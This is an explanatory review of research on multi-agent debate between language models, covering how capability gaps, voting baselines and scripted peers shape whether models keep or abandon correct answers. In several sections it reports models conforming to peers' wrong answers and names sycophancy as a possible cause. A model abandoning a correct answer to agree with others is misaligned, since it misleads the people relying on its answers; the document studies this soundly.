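# How differences in capability shape the way language models respond to debate and disagreement

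## How does debate between language models work, and what makes one model stronger?

In multi-agent debate, several language models answer the same question separately, read one another's answers and reasoning, and then revise their own answers. Seeing the reasoning lets each model check the others' work, which is meant to expose mistakes and sometimes does. But a model that started with the right answer can also abandon it after reading a wrong one. Many researchers are studying which happens more often, and whether it depends on how capable a model is compared with its peers. Most of their studies used small or older models, well behind the best of late 2026, so the percentages they report may not hold for newer ones.

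*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) sets out the version of debate that much later work follows. In one example, a school maths problem, two copies of ChatGPT separately calculate how many gems are in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The first copy gets the algebra wrong, resorts to trial and error and answers 225. The second correctly finds 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595. Each copy then receives the full responses, with an instruction to use them as additional information and give an updated answer. The first now uses the correct figure of 140 rubies, but wrongly subtracts 35 from the emeralds and answers 560. The second stays at 595. After one more exchange, both answer 595.

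Models do not always converge like this, so after the last round a majority vote decides the group's answer. In their main experiments, Du and colleagues used three copies of a March 2023 version of ChatGPT and two rounds. After its opening response, each model bases every new response on the question, its own previous response and the other models' previous responses. All the models revise at the same time, so two that disagree can in principle swap answers and still disagree.

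A group is same-model if its members are copies of one model, and mixed if they are different models. In each revision, the receiver is the model whose answer may change, and a peer is a model whose message it reads. The word "debate" also has an older use in AI safety research. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two models to argue against each other before a human judge, whereas multi-agent debate has no judge and the debaters' own final answers are the result.

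### Size, general scores and accuracy on the task

People call a model "stronger" when it has more parameters, scores higher on tests in general, or gets more answers right on the task at hand. These often go together, but not always.

Parameters are the numerical weights that training adjusts, and a model's name often gives their number. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has about 8 billion. The count is a fair guide to a model's strength within one family, but a poor one across families, because training data and methods differ and improve from year to year. The count can also be ambiguous. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at 20 billion parameters, of which only 3.6 billion are active at a time.

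The research organisation Epoch AI measures general ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests for models) into a single scale. A single scale makes sense because benchmarks tend to rank models similarly. Across 17 benchmarks, the median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories. Because the rankings are not identical, a model with lower general ability can still do better on a particular task. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also describes a weaker second pattern, in which some models do well at agentic tasks (acting over many steps) but less well at vision and mathematics than their general level would suggest.

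A smaller model can be more accurate on a task than a larger one. In *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) tested several models on 262 difficult competition math problems. Llama-70B solved 44.2% of them, Qwen-7B 58.7% and Gemma-3-12B 67.8%. In a debate between Llama-70B and Qwen-7B on these problems, the more accurate model would be a tenth the size of its opponent.

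This last meaning matters most for debate. A peer contributes an answer to the question and an argument for it, and its parameter count or record on other subjects helps only to the extent that it improves them. The useful measure is therefore the capability gap, which is the peer's accuracy minus the receiver's on the same task, in percentage points. When Qwen-7B is the receiver and Gemma-3-12B is the peer, the gap is +9.1 points. It is +21.5 points when the peer is OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which solved 80.2%.

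The gap depends partly on test conditions. Nilayam and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if their software could not read it, so a capable model that formats its answers badly will look weak. The gap is also an average, so it doesn't show which questions each model got right. If two models each get 60 of 100 questions right, but only 40 of those are the same questions, the gap is zero even though each model correctly answers 20 questions that the other gets wrong.

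### The four outcomes of a revision

Comparing accuracy before and after a debate shows only the net effect of answers that changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026), three copies of the model GLM-4.6 debated 200 exam questions, and accuracy fell slightly, from 76.0% to 75.5%. The group's majority answer went from right to wrong on 6 questions and from wrong to right on 5. It stayed right on 146 and wrong on 43.

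How often models change their answers is also a poor guide. In the same work, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers at nearly the same rate during debate, but the Llama groups lost 8.46% of their correct majorities, compared with 2.15% for the Sonnet groups.

We also need to know what the peer answered to tell whether it was responsible. The counts below are invented and cover one receiver and one peer answering 100 multiple-choice questions.

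| Before the revision | Questions | Receiver ends right | Receiver ends on the peer's wrong answer | Receiver ends on another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 40 | 40 | – | 0 |
| Receiver right, peer wrong | 20 | 14 | 5 | 1 |
| Receiver wrong, peer right | 25 | 15 | – | 10 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 1 | 6 | 8 |

Two of the rates are calculated without the peer's answer. *Corruption* is the share of right answers that become wrong. The receiver began with 60 right answers and 6 became wrong, so corruption is 10%. *Recovery* is the share of wrong answers that become right, which here is 16 of 40, or 40%.

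The other rates cover only questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The receiver was right and the peer wrong on 20 questions. *Resistance* is the share of these on which the receiver keeps its correct answer (14 of 20, or 70%), and *conformity* is the share on which it adopts the peer's wrong answer (5 of 20, or 25%). These two rates do not add up to 100% because the receiver moved to a third answer on one question. The peer was right and the receiver wrong on 25 questions, and *receptivity* is the share of these on which the receiver adopts the peer's correct answer (15 of 25, or 60%).

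Receptivity is narrower than recovery, since a model can also correct itself when no peer has the right answer. In an example from Du and colleagues, ChatGPT and Google's Bard both gave wrong answers at first to a problem about a download, and ChatGPT reached the right answer after reading Bard's wrong one.

Papers define conformity differently. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, count any switch to a peer's answer as conformity, whether that answer is right or wrong. Of the 960 such switches in their main experiment with GPT-4o, 349 were from a wrong answer to the right one.

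Recovery and corruption, together with the starting accuracy, fix the final accuracy:

final accuracy = starting accuracy × (1 − corruption) + (1 − starting accuracy) × recovery

For the invented receiver, this is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70, a gain of ten percentage points. With the same two rates, a receiver that starts at 90% ends at 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85, a loss of five points. A strong model has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix, so to keep its accuracy from falling, it has to be harder to talk out of a right answer than a weak model.

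Comparing the two rates takes care because the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder than those it gets right, as Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) point out in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*. A low recovery rate may reflect hard questions as much as a model's tendency to keep its answer.

### What a debate has to beat

Almost any debate does well when compared with a single attempt by a single model. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, gave Qwen2.5-7B 1,017 arithmetic word problems with awkwardly large numbers. One copy answering once got 25.6% right, and ten copies in debate got 58.8%. But the debating group also had ten attempts, a vote and two chances to revise, and any of these could account for the improvement. Ten copies that revised just as often without seeing one another's work got 61.0%.

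The simplest fair baseline for debate is a majority vote among the models' first answers, before any discussion. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) used this baseline to separate the gain due to voting from the gain due to communication, and voting accounted for most of the total in their tests. The original results from Du and colleagues are more mixed. On arithmetic, a single copy of the model scored 67.0%, the vote 69.0% and the debate 81.8%, so most of the gain came after the vote. On school maths, the scores were 77.0%, 81.0% and 85.0%, so voting and discussion each added four points, but each of these scores has an uncertainty of about four points.

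Unlike a vote before discussion, the reflection control accounts for answers that models would change on second thought, which can otherwise easily be credited to their peers. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the models work through the same questions for the same number of rounds and receive the same messages, but without their peers' responses. Hao and colleagues took questions on which five copies of GPT-4o disagreed and asked each copy to reconsider alone, and 37% of the answers changed. The rate was about 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74% for Qwen3-Plus. Wording also affected the rate in a separate check with GPT-4o, where an explicit request to reconsider changed about twice as many answers as a neutral request to answer again.

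Whether debate appears to help can depend on what it is compared with. In the main GPT-4o experiment, the vote was right on 76.22% of all questions before discussion and on 77.35% after the copies had read one another's reasoning. The vote was also right on 77.35% after each copy had reflected alone, so debate did slightly better than the initial vote but no better than solitary reflection.

For mixed groups there is a tougher test, the best-member baseline: the accuracy of the group's most accurate model working alone. A group can fall below it before anyone has spoken. Take a question with two options and three voters who are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, independently of one another. The majority is right in three cases:

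- All three are right: 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.324.
- The strong voter and exactly one weak voter are right: 0.9 × (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.432.
- The strong voter is wrong and both weak voters are right: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036.

In total, the vote is right 79.2% of the time, while the strong voter alone is right 90% of the time. The vote differs from the strong voter's answer only when both weak voters agree against it. This corrects a wrong answer 3.6% of the time and replaces a right one 14.4% of the time. Adding two voters who are each right 60% of the time helps only if the third voter is right less than about 69% of the time. To match the strong voter's 90%, the weak voters would each have to be right 75% of the time.

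At least one of the three is still right 98.4% of the time, but the group can reach this any-correct ceiling only if something always picks a member that is right. The figure is also optimistic because it assumes independent errors, while real models share many of their mistakes.

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested three models on a broad exam benchmark. Alone, GPT-4o-mini scored 82.6%, Llama-3.1-8B 55.6% and Mistral-7B 34.0%. A vote among the three scored 57.8% before discussion and 63.4% after it. Debate therefore raised the group's score by more than five points but left it 19 points below GPT-4o-mini's. Whether that counts against debate depends on what the user could have done instead. Using GPT-4o-mini alone would have been better, but to choose it before the answers were marked, the user would have needed some other way of knowing it was the best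 of the three.

### Scripted and live peers

Experiments also differ in where the peers' messages come from. Some use scripted peers, whose messages the experimenters wrote. Qu and colleagues showed each model six scripted peers with invented names and stock phrases such as "I think this answer is (B)". The six were all right, all wrong, or split. Hussain and Nielbo used four scripted "AI assistants" to put 23 models under identical pressure. With scripted peers, if one model yields more often than another, the reason can't be that its peers were more persuasive.

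But a scripted peer has no accuracy of its own, so there is no capability gap to measure. Its wrong answers often come with little or no reasoning and may be chosen arbitrarily, whereas a real model's mistakes would be plausible.

In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) used live peers, meaning actual models. They had two models classify the same texts separately, kept the cases where the models disagreed, and showed one model the other's answer and explanation. The two then swapped roles on the same texts. This design can show which of two particular models changes its answer more readily and, where the correct answers are known, whether a more accurate peer helps the receiver more. The reasons are harder to identify because changing the peer also changes the style of argument, the mistakes it makes and the questions on which the two models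 disagree.

Live groups also show how often each situation arises. Hao and colleagues looked at copies of GPT-4o that began with a wrong answer and kept it when they reflected alone. Of these, 49.2% had no peer with the right answer, and only 11.3% faced a majority that was right. A mistaken model in a group like that would rarely encounter the unanimous, correct peers of a scripted experiment.

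## Do groups of stronger and weaker models improve by debating?

Groups that mix stronger and weaker models improve in some experiments and get worse in others. Wynn and colleagues found that debate lowered the scores of most of their mixed groups, but in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025), accuracy on small logic puzzles rose from 17.3% to 69.3%. The two studies used different tasks and baselines and started from very different accuracies, which explains much of the disagreement.

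### GPT-4o-mini with weaker partners

Wynn and colleagues formed groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and ran two rounds of debate. They used three tasks: CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge), MMLU (exam questions from 57 subjects) and GSM8K (school maths word problems). Each result is an average over five runs of 100 questions. GPT-4o-mini was the most accurate model on every task, and Mistral-7B was the least accurate.

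| Group | Task | Vote before debate (%) | Vote after debate (%) | Best member alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of each model | MMLU | 57.8 | 63.4 | 82.6 |
| 1 GPT-4o-mini, 2 Llamas | GSM8K | 88.4 | 92.8 | 93.2 |
| 2 GPT-4o-minis, 1 Llama | GSM8K | 93.6 | 94.6 | 93.2 |
| 2 GPT-4o-minis, 1 Mistral | MMLU | 82.8 | 80.8 | 82.6 |
| 1 GPT-4o-mini, 2 Mistrals | GSM8K | 90.2 | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| 1 GPT-4o-mini, 2 Mistrals | MMLU | 65.8 | 58.8 | 82.6 |
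| 1 Llama, 2 Mistrals | MMLU | 40.0 | 28.0 | 55.6 |

Across seven mixed groups and three tasks, debate lowered the accuracy of the group's vote in 15 of 21 results and raised it in 6. All seven groups did worse after debate on CommonsenseQA, while four of the seven did better on GSM8K. Only one group, two GPT-4o-minis and a Llama on GSM8K, finished above its best member, and its 1.4-point lead is within the margin of error.

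Wynn and colleagues conclude that a weaker model can make a group perform worse even when stronger models outnumber it. The clearest case is two Llamas joined by a Mistral, which lost 8.0 points on CommonsenseQA, 8.2 on MMLU and 6.8 on GSM8K. But three Llamas debating each other also lost 4.4, 3.8 and 3.4 points, so about half of the loss occurred without a weaker model in the group. The groups with two GPT-4o-minis changed by at most 2.2 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance given standard errors of up to about three points.

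### How ties affect the measured harm

The vote before debate is an odd baseline in some of these groups. The group with one GPT-4o-mini and two Mistrals scored 90.2% on GSM8K before any discussion. For the right answer to get two of the three votes, at least one Mistral has to be right. Each Mistral is right on about 34.2% of the questions, so together they can cover at most about 68.4%, and only if they never both get the same question right. So on at least a fifth of the questions, the group got credit for an answer that only GPT-4o-mini had given.

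Breaking ties at random would not produce the group's score of 90.2%, because GPT-4o-mini would win only a third of the three-way splits and the vote could reach about 77% at most. Wynn and colleagues describe the step as majority voting and filtering but give no rule for ties. Perhaps their program took the first answer on its list and GPT-4o-mini came first, or perhaps it discarded Mistral answers that it could not parse. In both cases GPT-4o-mini's answer would decide the result unless the two Mistrals agreed on a wrong number, which would explain why the group's score is so close to GPT-4o-mini's own 93.2%.

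The fall from 90.2% to 87.8% therefore comes closer to comparing debate with the strongest member than with an ordinary vote. If ties had gone to a random member, the starting score would have been at least 13 points lower, and the same debate might well have counted as a gain.

The group with one of each model seems to have the opposite problem. If the models' errors were independent, at least two of the three would be right on 62% of the MMLU questions, or on fewer if they find the same questions hard. The vote scored 57.8%, so GPT-4o-mini is unlikely to have won many ties. Models agree more often after a debate, so some of this group's 5.6-point gain may come from having fewer ties that the vote could get wrong.

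### Which answers changed

Wynn and colleagues also counted changes in individual models' answers, which don't depend on any vote. More answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and most models that began with a wrong answer still had one at the end. On MMLU, the score of three Mistral models fell from 33.6% to 24.4%, about what guessing among four options would give. This drop can't be because accurate models have more right answers to lose, since the Mistral models started with far more wrong answers than right ones.

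A model was most likely to abandon a right answer when neither of its peers shared it, and less likely as more peers agreed. Wynn and colleagues interpret this as social pressure. Some of it may be reasonable doubt, since disagreement from two peers is evidence of a mistake, and a model is more likely to be alone in its answer when the question is hard. Experiments with scripted peers better separate these two explanations. On GSM8K, both the strongest model (GPT-4o-mini) and the weakest (Mistral) were far less likely than Llama to give up a right answer, so this tendency did not simply rise or fall with ability.

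One possible cause is sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the people they talk to, which might extend to other models. To counter it, Wynn and colleagues borrowed an idea from political science, where paying survey respondents for correct answers reduces partisan bias. They told each model that it would receive a payoff of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and that its goal was to maximise the total. This did not noticeably reduce the number of right answers that became wrong, and in many cases the number went up. The result doesn't rule out sycophancy, but it shows that asking for correct answers is not enough, and doing so helps little when a model can't tell which answer is right.

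### Large gains on logic puzzles

Wu and colleagues used puzzles in which every player is a knight, who always tells the truth, a knave, who always lies, or a spy, who may do either. In one four-player puzzle, Rachel says that she and Violet have the same role, and Violet says that Rachel is telling the truth. Olivia says that exactly one of those two is truthful. Peter makes a more complicated claim, and the puzzle includes a hint that exactly one player is a spy. In the solution, Rachel and Violet are knights, Olivia is a knave and Peter is the spy. Finding this solution takes several steps, but a model can check a proposed solution by going through the statements one at a time.

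Each model in a group first assigned a role to every player. The group then discussed the players one at a time. For each player, each model stated which peers it agreed with and why, then wrote a complete new solution to the puzzle. After a final revision, a majority vote decided each player's role, and GPT-5 acted as supervisor when the vote produced no winner. A puzzle counted as solved only if every role was correct.

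| Players in the puzzle | Group before (%) | Group after (%) | Average member before (%) | Average member after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.3 | 69.3 | 35.3 | 77.1 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 46.7 | 27.1 | 55.6 |
| 8 | 3.3 | 36.0 | 22.7 | 44.9 |

The tie-breaker, GPT-5, was much stronger than most of the debaters and read the whole discussion before deciding, so it could have solved some puzzles itself. But the debaters' own final answers don't involve GPT-5, and their average accuracy rose by 42 points on the smallest puzzles and 22 on the largest. Most of the improvement must have happened before GPT-5 broke any ties.

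It is less clear that the improvement came from the peers, because Wu and colleagues report no control in which models reflect on their answers without peers. In a four-player puzzle, each model wrote four new solutions during the discussion and a fifth at the end, and could check each one against the puzzle's statements. Some of the gain probably came from these extra attempts.

The gain also looks larger because the groups started from a low score. Before the debate, they solved fewer puzzles than their average member did. This can happen when two weak models outvote a strong one, or when the group votes on each player separately and combines parts of incompatible solutions.

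The averages also don't show whether a group beat its best member. The default team had a strong model (GPT-5-nano), a middling one (Qwen-Turbo) and a weak one (Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite). Suppose one member of such a team solved 90% of the four-player puzzles alone and the others solved 8% each. Their average would be 35.3%, the same as in the table, but a final group score of 69.3% would be well below the best member's 90%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the strongest model available limits what the group can achieve.

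Their statistical analysis suggests that the starting point matters. Groups whose members initially got ten percentage points more of the roles right tended to finish about six points higher. Larger teams also did better, but the added fourth member was the strongest model, so the benefit may come from its ability rather than the number of debaters.

### Wrong majorities and the "strong model paradox"

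Wu and colleagues also followed models that began a discussion in a wrong majority. Gemini-2.5-Flash ended with the right answer in 34.4% of these cases and GPT-5-mini in 30.0%, compared with 3.6% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite in the default team. These figures measure recovery from a wrong answer, so they don't show how well a model would defend a right one. Models that began in a correct majority stayed right more than 97% of the time.

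The gap between 34.4% and 3.6% is large, but the models had different teammates, and these rates depend partly on who a model is grouped with. A model is easier to correct if the one dissenter in its group is right and argues well. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's rate changed noticeably from one team to another.

The same difficulty affects what Wu and colleagues call the strong model paradox. They had another model, DeepSeek-R1, rate the debaters' arguments, then measured how often teammates reached the correct answer after a good argument. On eight-player puzzles, the rate was 80% when the good argument came from GPT-5-mini and 93% when it came from the weaker GPT-4.1-mini. They attribute the gap to weaker models being unable to judge the quality of a strong model's reasoning.

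However, GPT-5-mini's arguments went to Qwen-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, while GPT-4.1-mini's went to Qwen-Flash and the much stronger Gemini-2.5-Flash, which is more likely to be right whatever arguments it receives. The puzzles may also have differed, because a weak model probably produces its good arguments on easier ones. The explanation could still be correct, but testing it would require giving the same model arguments from both GPT models on the same puzzles.

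DeepSeek-R1 was also given the correct solution when it rated the arguments. Wu and colleagues report that models following highly rated arguments were right over 90% of the time, but arguments for the right answer were more likely to get high ratings.

### Why the results point in different directions

The difference in starting accuracy alone could produce much of the contrast. Suppose that, in both experiments, debate made 10% of correct answers wrong and 40% of wrong answers correct. Accuracy would rise from 17.3% to about 49% in the puzzle groups, which had few correct answers to lose, but fall from 90.2% to about 85% in the GSM8K groups with GPT-4o-mini, which had few wrong answers to correct.

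The effect of debate probably also depends on the task. A model can test a proposed solution to a logic puzzle even if it could not have found the solution itself. A question about everyday knowledge gives the model much less to test, so it has to rely more on what it already believes or on how many peers disagree. The results from Wynn and colleagues fit this explanation. All ten groups, including same-model groups, lost accuracy on CommonsenseQA, while six of the ten gained on GSM8K, where a model can check the arithmetic. This evidence is only suggestive, since the models' starting accuracies also varied between tasks.

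The choice of baseline explains some of the remaining difference between the results. Wu and colleagues compared each group with its own first vote. By that standard, the group with one of each model in the other experiment also improved on MMLU and GSM8K. It seems to fail on those two tasks only when compared with GPT-4o-mini alone.

### When the members are close in ability

If a weak member causes the trouble, pairs of similar models should do better. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, tested this by having two models look for errors in GPT-4's answers. They scored the results with a measure called F2, which combines precision P (the share of flagged answers that really contain an error) with recall R (the share of faulty answers that the models flag):

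F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

The measure penalises missed errors more than false alarms. The scores below, on a scale from 0 to 100, are averages over ten runs of a debate in which the models try to agree.

| Pair | Stronger model alone | Weaker model alone | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B | 81.0 | 77.3 | 82.1 or 82.4, depending on their order |
| GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-Small | 81.0 | 62.4 | 76.9 |
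| Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-Small | 77.3 | 62.4 | 77.2 |

The well-matched pair scored slightly higher than either of its members. Adding Mistral-Small lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by about four points but barely lowered Llama's, even though Mistral-Small was far behind both. A weak partner can therefore lower the score, but the size of the gap doesn't determine the result.

Chen and colleagues argue that aiming for agreement is itself harmful because it removes useful disagreements. An ideal judge can never do better with part of a discussion than with all of it, and does worse if the missing part would sometimes have changed the verdict. They found that the pairs settled disputed cases largely without regard to which answer was right, and they describe the pairs' scores as close to the average of the two models. In the repeated runs, however, both pairs with Mistral-Small scored five to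 seven points above their average, so the stronger model did have more influence.

They also tried a procedure in which the debaters had to supply missing evidence, quote the text they relied on and accept each other's correct points. A judge, which was a copy of one of the two debaters, then read the discussion and decided. This raised the F2 score of GPT-4o-mini and Llama to 83.5, and that of Llama and Mistral-Small to 79.8, both above the stronger member alone. GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-Small reached 79.4, still below GPT-4o-mini's 81.0. The procedure also beat a vote among 28 sampled answers, so this is one of the better results for debate. But F2 penalises false alarms less than missed errors, so some of the gain could come from the models reporting errors more readily.

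### Is mixing models a remedy?

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, found that most debates between copies of one model did no better than a single copy reasoning step by step. Mixing models was the most reliable way they found to improve the debates. They used four existing debate procedures and chose at random between GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B each time a debater had to respond. A debater could therefore be one model in the first round and the other in the second, whereas in most mixed groups each debater remains the same model throughout.

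Across nine benchmarks, mixing GPT-4o-mini and Llama improved all four procedures by 2.7% to 8.2% relative to the average of two same-model debates, one with each model. Someone who could use either model would want to compare mixing with the better of the two, which was GPT-4o-mini on average under every procedure. Compared with the GPT-4o-mini debates, mixing gained 2.4, 2.3 and 0.3 percentage points under three procedures and lost 1.7 points under the fourth.

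The best mixed debate averaged 76.7%, while GPT-4o-mini working alone averaged 77.0% when told to think step by step. This comparison is a little unfair to debate because the debaters did not get that instruction, which Zhang and colleagues found improved debate. A vote among several step-by-step answers from GPT-4o-mini did better than a single answer. It also beat the mixed debate on five of the seven benchmarks where both had scores, although their averages across the seven were nearly equal (80.4% and 80.0%). Mixing models improved debate in these tests but did not make it clearly better than using step-by-step answers from the stronger model alone.

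With smaller models, it is doubtful that mixed groups outperform even same-model debate. In *M3MAD-Bench*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) combined models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters and found no improvement in most cases. They suggest that models from different developers may still reason in much the same way.

### Mixed debate against an equal number of votes

A mixed group could still be useful if discussion made better use of its members than a vote does. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) provides the most direct test. Ferreira and colleagues sorted 19 open models into strong, middling and weak, then assembled 80 teams of three that covered every combination of these levels. Each model gave three responses in a debate, for a total of nine, so they compared each debate with a vote among nine independent answers, three from each of the same models.

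The vote did slightly better than debate. Over four tasks (arithmetic, GSM8K, MMLU and CommonsenseQA), the vote averaged 89.4% and debate 88.4%, a difference of 1.04 points (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 1.61). A second set of questions gave nearly the same difference. Debate won 83 of the 320 comparisons. It did better in teams of five made from four different models, where it roughly tied with a vote among 15 answers. Its only clear win was on MMLU, with a team of this kind that had two copies of its weakest model.

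Yet the debates themselves mostly helped. In a separate check on ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% in the first vote to 87.2% after one exchange, and further rounds added nothing. Mixed teams overturned 63.7% of their wrong first majorities, compared with 42.9% for same-model teams. Across the debates, answers changed from wrong to right about twice as often as from right to wrong. So debate can beat a vote among three first answers and still lose to a vote among nine, and studies that compare debate only with the smaller vote will tend to favour debate.

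Weak and middling teams sometimes did much better than their best member. In 19 combinations of team and task, debate beat the best member's solo score by at least ten points. But in those combinations, the vote beat the best member by an average of 16.4 points, compared with 13.5 for debate. The benefit came from pooling different models, and the discussion slightly reduced it.

Ferreira and colleagues tested only open models with at most 109 billion parameters, and the four tasks above all have short, checkable answers. On a fifth task, the models wrote biographies of computer scientists, and a panel of other models checked each claim against a reference article. Debate between copies of one model did worse here too, with 55.6% of its verifiable claims correct, compared with 64.6% for nine biographies written independently. The researchers also found a technical fault that may affect older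 results. If a debate's transcript, which grows every round, fills the space a model has for text, the model returns an empty answer that counts as wrong. In their same-model tests, debate initially scored 1.84 points below the vote, but only 0.06 points below after they gave the models more space.

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes two theoretical accounts of whether debate helps. In Hu and colleagues' account, debate can beat the initial majority vote under certain conditions. Choi and colleagues treat debate as a martingale, a random process whose expected next value equals its present one, so individual models may become more or less accurate, but debate doesn't make them more accurate on average.

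The second account assumes that the debaters are alike, and a mixed group breaks that assumption. Suppose a strong model is right with probability p and a weak one with probability q. Discussion moves the strong model a fraction a of the way towards the weak model's accuracy, and the weak model a fraction b of the way towards the strong one's. Their average accuracy then changes by

(b − a)(p − q) / 2

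With accuracies of 80% and 50%, a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, the average rises from 65% to 71%, although the strong model drops from 80% to 77%. If a and b are swapped, the average falls by six points, and if they are equal, it stays the same.

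## Are stronger models harder to talk out of a correct answer?

More accurate models tend to be harder to talk out of a correct answer, but being larger does not reliably make a model more resistant. A model that keeps its correct answers to easy questions can still abandon them on questions near the limit of its ability. Models that keep more of their correct answers also tend to accept fewer corrections.

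Most of the evidence comes from scripted peers, so it mainly shows how models respond to disagreement itself rather than to arguments.

### Accuracy and size

In the largest experiment, Hussain and Nielbo tested 23 open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Each model first answered questions on its own, drawn from MMLU, GPQA (difficult multiple-choice science questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions without answer options). The researchers then repeated the questions it had answered correctly, adding a note that four other AI assistants had all agreed on another answer, which was wrong. The model did not see its own earlier answer, and in most conditions it had to reply without working through the question first.

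On average, the models switched to the peers' wrong answer on 22.8% of the MMLU questions they had answered correctly, 54.8% of those on GPQA and 71.0% of those on SimpleQA. Other versions of the note had weaker or slightly stronger effects.

| Peers in the note | MMLU (%) | GPQA (%) | SimpleQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong | 11.2 | 36.5 | 42.5 |
| Three wrong, one right | 15.3 | 46.0 | 54.9 |
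| Four wrong | 22.8 | 54.8 | 71.0 |
| Four wrong, all "absolutely certain" | 18.6 | 48.2 | 58.3 |
| Four wrong, with a one-line reason | 24.9 | 54.9 | 74.2 |

Peers were less persuasive when they claimed to be certain. Giving a one-line reason had only a small effect, but the reason was an empty phrase about "the standard interpretation", so this result doesn't show how models respond to real arguments.

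Models varied widely around these averages. On MMLU, Yi-1.5-34B gave up 1.8% of its correct answers and DeepSeek-V2-Lite gave up 83.7%. More accurate models generally gave up fewer, with a correlation of −0.64 on MMLU and −0.49 on GPQA. Accuracy therefore accounts for about two-fifths of the variation between models on MMLU (0.64² ≈ 0.41).

Something besides accuracy must also affect how often models conform. Ranking the models by conformity gave almost the same order on MMLU and GPQA (a rank correlation of 0.97), so the tendency to follow peers seems fairly stable across multiple-choice tests. It carried over less well to SimpleQA, where Yi-1.5-34B gave up 63.0% of its right answers and accuracy was only weakly correlated with conformity (−0.17). The average model got only 9.4% of the SimpleQA questions right, which leaves little room for differences in accuracy to show.

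Size made no visible difference on MMLU, where the correlation between conformity and active parameters was +0.01. Microsoft's phi-4, the smallest model in total parameters at 14 billion, gave up 6.0% of its right answers, while the largest, Apertus-70B, gave up 19.5%. But with only 23 models, a true correlation anywhere between about −0.4 and +0.4 could easily produce this result. The models also belong to 19 families and came out between 2023 and 2026, so the comparison sets newer small models against older large ones. The result suggests that size is a poor guide when choosing among such models, but it doesn't show whether a larger version of the same model would be harder to sway.

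### Lucky guesses

A model can pick the right option by guessing, and there is little reason to keep a guess when four peers disagree. This could make weaker models look easier to sway than they are.

Suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each. The stronger one has learned 80 of the answers and guesses the other 20, getting 5 right by luck. The weaker one has learned 40 and guesses 60, getting 15 right. If both models keep every answer they have learned and abandon every guess, the stronger one gives up 5 of its 85 right answers, or 6%, while the weaker one gives up 15 of 55, or 27%. The weaker model appears more than four times as easy to sway, even though both are equally firm about the answers they have learned.

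Random guesses among four options are wrong three times as often as they are right. If a model with accuracy a makes all its mistakes by guessing, the lucky share of its right answers is therefore

(1 − a) / 3a

Average accuracy on GPQA was 36.9%, so as many as 57% of the correct answers could be lucky guesses, compared with about 12% on MMLU.

To reduce this problem, Hussain and Nielbo looked separately at correct answers that a model had kept when a single peer disagreed, since these were less likely to be guesses. Four wrong peers still overturned 14.7% of them on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA, compared with 73.4% and 84.0% of the other correct answers. The correlation between conformity and accuracy barely changed on MMLU (−0.62) but weakened to −0.40 on GPQA, just short of conventional significance with 23 models.

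This check is useful, but it doesn't cleanly separate knowledge from luck. It selects answers by how well they withstood one peer, then measures how well they withstand four. At the first step, a model that readily follows peers would lose some answers it knew, and another model might keep a lucky guess. The MMLU result is still fairly convincing, because lucky guesses are a small share of the correct answers there.

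### Could twelve models show an effect of size?

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) also tested smaller models. Its 12 open models came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and had 3 to 72 billion parameters. On nine tasks, each model saw seven scripted participants give the same wrong answer to a question it had answered correctly on its own. The models adopted that wrong answer 13.3% of the time on average.

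Larger models were consistently more accurate on the tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.949 between size and accuracy. The correlation between size and conformity was −0.466, which suggests that larger models yield less, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.127). The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.820 to +0.147, so the data are compatible with a strong effect of size or with none.

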